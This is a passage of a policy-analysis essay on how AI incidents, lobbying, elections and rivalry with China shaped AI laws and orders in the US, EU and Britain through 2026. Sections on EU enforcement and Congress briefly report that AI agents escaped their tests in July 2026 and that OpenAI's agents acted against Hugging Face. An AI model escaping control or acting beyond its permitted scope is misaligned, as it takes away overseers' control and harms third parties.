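The international effort that began at Bletchley also changed direction. In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, whose other members included Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. But the organisers of the next major summit, in Paris in February 2025, called it the AI *Action* Summit. Sixty countries signed its declaration on inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States and Britain refused. That month Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the American institute became the Center for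 AI Standards and Innovation.

Downs expected the agencies created during a burst of attention to outlive it, and these two did, though with different names and somewhat different purposes. But in August 2024 Britain's new Labour government cancelled £1.3 billion that its predecessor had promised for computing projects, including £500 million for AI research. It said the previous government had not properly funded the commitments.

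Statutes have been more durable. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, almost four years after ChatGPT's launch. In the United States, the states kept passing AI laws after the federal government had turned towards deregulation. Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on such laws, but the Senate removed it from a spending bill in July 2025. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

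Some of these laws, such as California's, are only loosely tied to any one event. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required safety testing of frontier models before release. He then commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and a year after the veto he signed a milder law that requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents. Nobody has connected the change to a particular demonstration, and it looks more like the result of ordinary bargaining over an issue that stayed on the agenda.

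The trigger is clearer for another California law, which Newsom signed in October 2025. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to add safeguards for minors. Stanford HAI reports that American lawmakers had increased their scrutiny of such chatbots after the widely reported suicide of a teenager. The law's contents closely match the harm, as Birkland's theory would predict, because the harm fell on an easily identifiable group with obvious advocates in the victims' parents.

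### Mythos and the order of June 2026

The Trump administration had mostly left AI developers alone until Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. On 2 June, Trump signed an order that asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before wider release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called the order a marked change from the president's hands-off approach.

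The order's timing, its subject and commentary at the time all connect it with Mythos. The order deals mainly with finding and fixing weaknesses in software, the skill that had led Anthropic to keep Mythos from general release. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, reported that Mythos had driven concern in both Washington and Brussels since April, and that the day before Trump signed, the European Commission had confirmed its own agreement to get access to the model. King & Spalding (2026), another law firm, wrote more cautiously that the order followed heightened attention to frontier models' cybersecurity capabilities. Together, this evidence makes Mythos the most likely cause of the order, though none of it is an official's account of why Trump signed.

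The order's approach partly predated Mythos, though. PPC Land noted that it closely resembled the review Trump had abolished 17 months earlier. The biggest difference is that Trump's review is voluntary, whereas Biden's was mandatory. The order expressly disclaims any licensing system, and the White House said that overseeing AI models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Even so, Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised companies that the framework could become the basis for more substantial oversight.

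Trump had been due to sign a version of the order on 21 May but called it off. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), the worry was that it could make the United States less competitive in AI. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, found only two notable differences between the May draft and the final order, both in the section on early access. Mythos seems to have been enough to get the president to consider early access, but rivalry with other countries influenced the order's terms and almost stopped it.

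### The order that took two models offline

Anthropic opened a Mythos-class model to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic had restored access by the next day.

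The models' capabilities were clearly part of the reason, since nobody would fear the export of a weak model. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, reported concern in Washington that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse advanced AI. The release on 9 June changed who could use a model like Mythos, but it was not a surprise feat like ChatGPT, because officials had known about Mythos for two months.

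The speed suggests an improvised decision. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the government's export-control bureau, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the action or was required to. Anthropic and the administration were already in a dispute. According to LeoDex's *Trump administration freezes Anthropic's frontier AI models over export controls* (2026), federal agencies had stopped using the company's products in February on the administration's orders, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for certain kinds of surveillance and autonomous weapons. LeoDex is a weak source, and a dispute does not prove a motive. But the dispute makes this episode poor evidence of how the government would respond to the same model from a company on good terms with it.

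### Europe after the agent escapes

AI agents escaped their tests in July 2026. The European Commission's authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure, but the EU had fixed that date two years earlier.

In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, revealed that the Commission's AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the requests concerned the summer's escapes and that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or be delayed until January (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*,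 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

This action is more directly linked to an event than any other government action of 2026, because the Commission's questions are reportedly about the escapes themselves. It is less certain that the questions will lead to anything, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disputed whether the Act applies. If it does, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

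The European case also shows how long an event's effects can take to appear. ChatGPT helped to put rules on general-purpose models into the Act in 2023, and the Commission may now enforce those rules because of a different event. At the end of 2023, there was only a provisional deal, and no company had to do anything differently.

### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government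 evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

That last clause closely matches what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, so the drafters probably had the incident in mind. The evidence that it influenced the other provisions is mostly their timing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended a regulator that approves powerful models to the Senate in May 2023. If one of these bills becomes law, much of it will consist of ideas proposed years earlier.

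### Why worried voters do not produce laws

AI has been a low priority for American voters, so a law is not inevitable even though most Americans are worried about AI in polls. In the poll that Jain described for The Argument, an American magazine, 27% of registered voters thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. The poll covered 3,008 people between 29 May and 3 June 2026.

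A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but left it out of their top two, and about 2% thought so and put it in their top two. So roughly 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely ranked AI that highly, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes these estimates imprecise, but expecting extinction seems to make surprisingly little difference to how people rank AI.

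Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. Voters in the poll opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Some people may also call extinction likely without having thought much about it, or believe it but doubt that any politician could prevent it. Under any of these explanations, a legislator who ignores AI will lose few votes, whereas one who regulates it may make enemies of companies that care about little else.

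An issue's salience can also rise quickly. Jain compared AI with abortion in the United States. Polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* had not shown how much the decision would hurt Republicans. If AI is similar, an event that harms many voters could change how they vote even if it barely changes how worried they say they are.

It's unclear whether AI's salience had risen by the midterm elections of November 2026. The Argument's poll came before the agent escapes and the AI companies' calls for a slowdown, so the 6% may be out of date. Data centres were a prominent issue in major races, but people can oppose a data centre without ranking AI itself any higher. The autumn polls that found widespread worry measured concern, not salience. A rise could be shown only by repeating the same ranking question just before the election.

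Executive action needs less public pressure. Trump signed the June order while The Argument was still polling voters, most of whom did not rank AI among their main issues. The order probably depended on what officials believed about Mythos and security.

### Events, or lobbying, elections and China?

A sceptic could explain most of this record without AI events. Elections determined whether Biden's order survived. Fear of falling behind rivals, especially China, helped stop the signing in May 2026. Fear of what rivals might do with American models motivated the export controls. Washington had already restricted China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT launched.

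Companies have also tried to limit what governments do. Weatherbed, in *OpenAI lobbied the EU to avoid harsher AI regulations*, describes how OpenAI opposed parts of the draft AI Act that would have firmly restricted general-purpose systems. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, two of which had promising AI start-ups, argued for self-regulation of the underlying models instead of binding rules. The share of witnesses at congressional AI hearings who came from industry rose from 13% in 2017–18 to 37% in 2025, while the share from government fell from 35% to 10%. Companies know the most about frontier models, so some of that change would have happened without lobbying, but Congress increasingly hears about AI from the industry it might regulate.

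These forces explain the direction of policy, and whether it lasted, better than any demonstration does, but they are worse at explaining its timing. Companies lobbied and American officials worried about China in both 2022 and 2023, so neither can easily explain why Congress heard from seven times as many witnesses in 2023. An election explains why Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but there was no election between then and his own order on early access to models, which came after Mythos.

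Kingdon's theory fits this record best. In the EU, an event drew attention to a known gap while a bill was open for amendment. In June 2026, Mythos revived an approach that the same president had rejected. Britain fits less well because it had little prepared, which may be why it responded with a summit and an institute but no new legal duties. California's chatbot law fits Birkland's expectation that identifiable victims matter, but the White House responded to Mythos within two months even though it had harmed nobody. Events may also have a cumulative effect. Members of Congress had seen both Mythos and the escapes by the time they received the three proposals, and no one can say which would have been enough on its own.

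Kingdon's account is easy to adjust after the fact to fit what happened, so it would be more convincing if it passed a test set in advance. The three December proposals offer one. The problem has attention and the drafts exist, but the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer and the president has insisted on a voluntary system. If Kingdon's account is right, none of the three will become law until that opposition weakens, even if more agents escape in the meantime.
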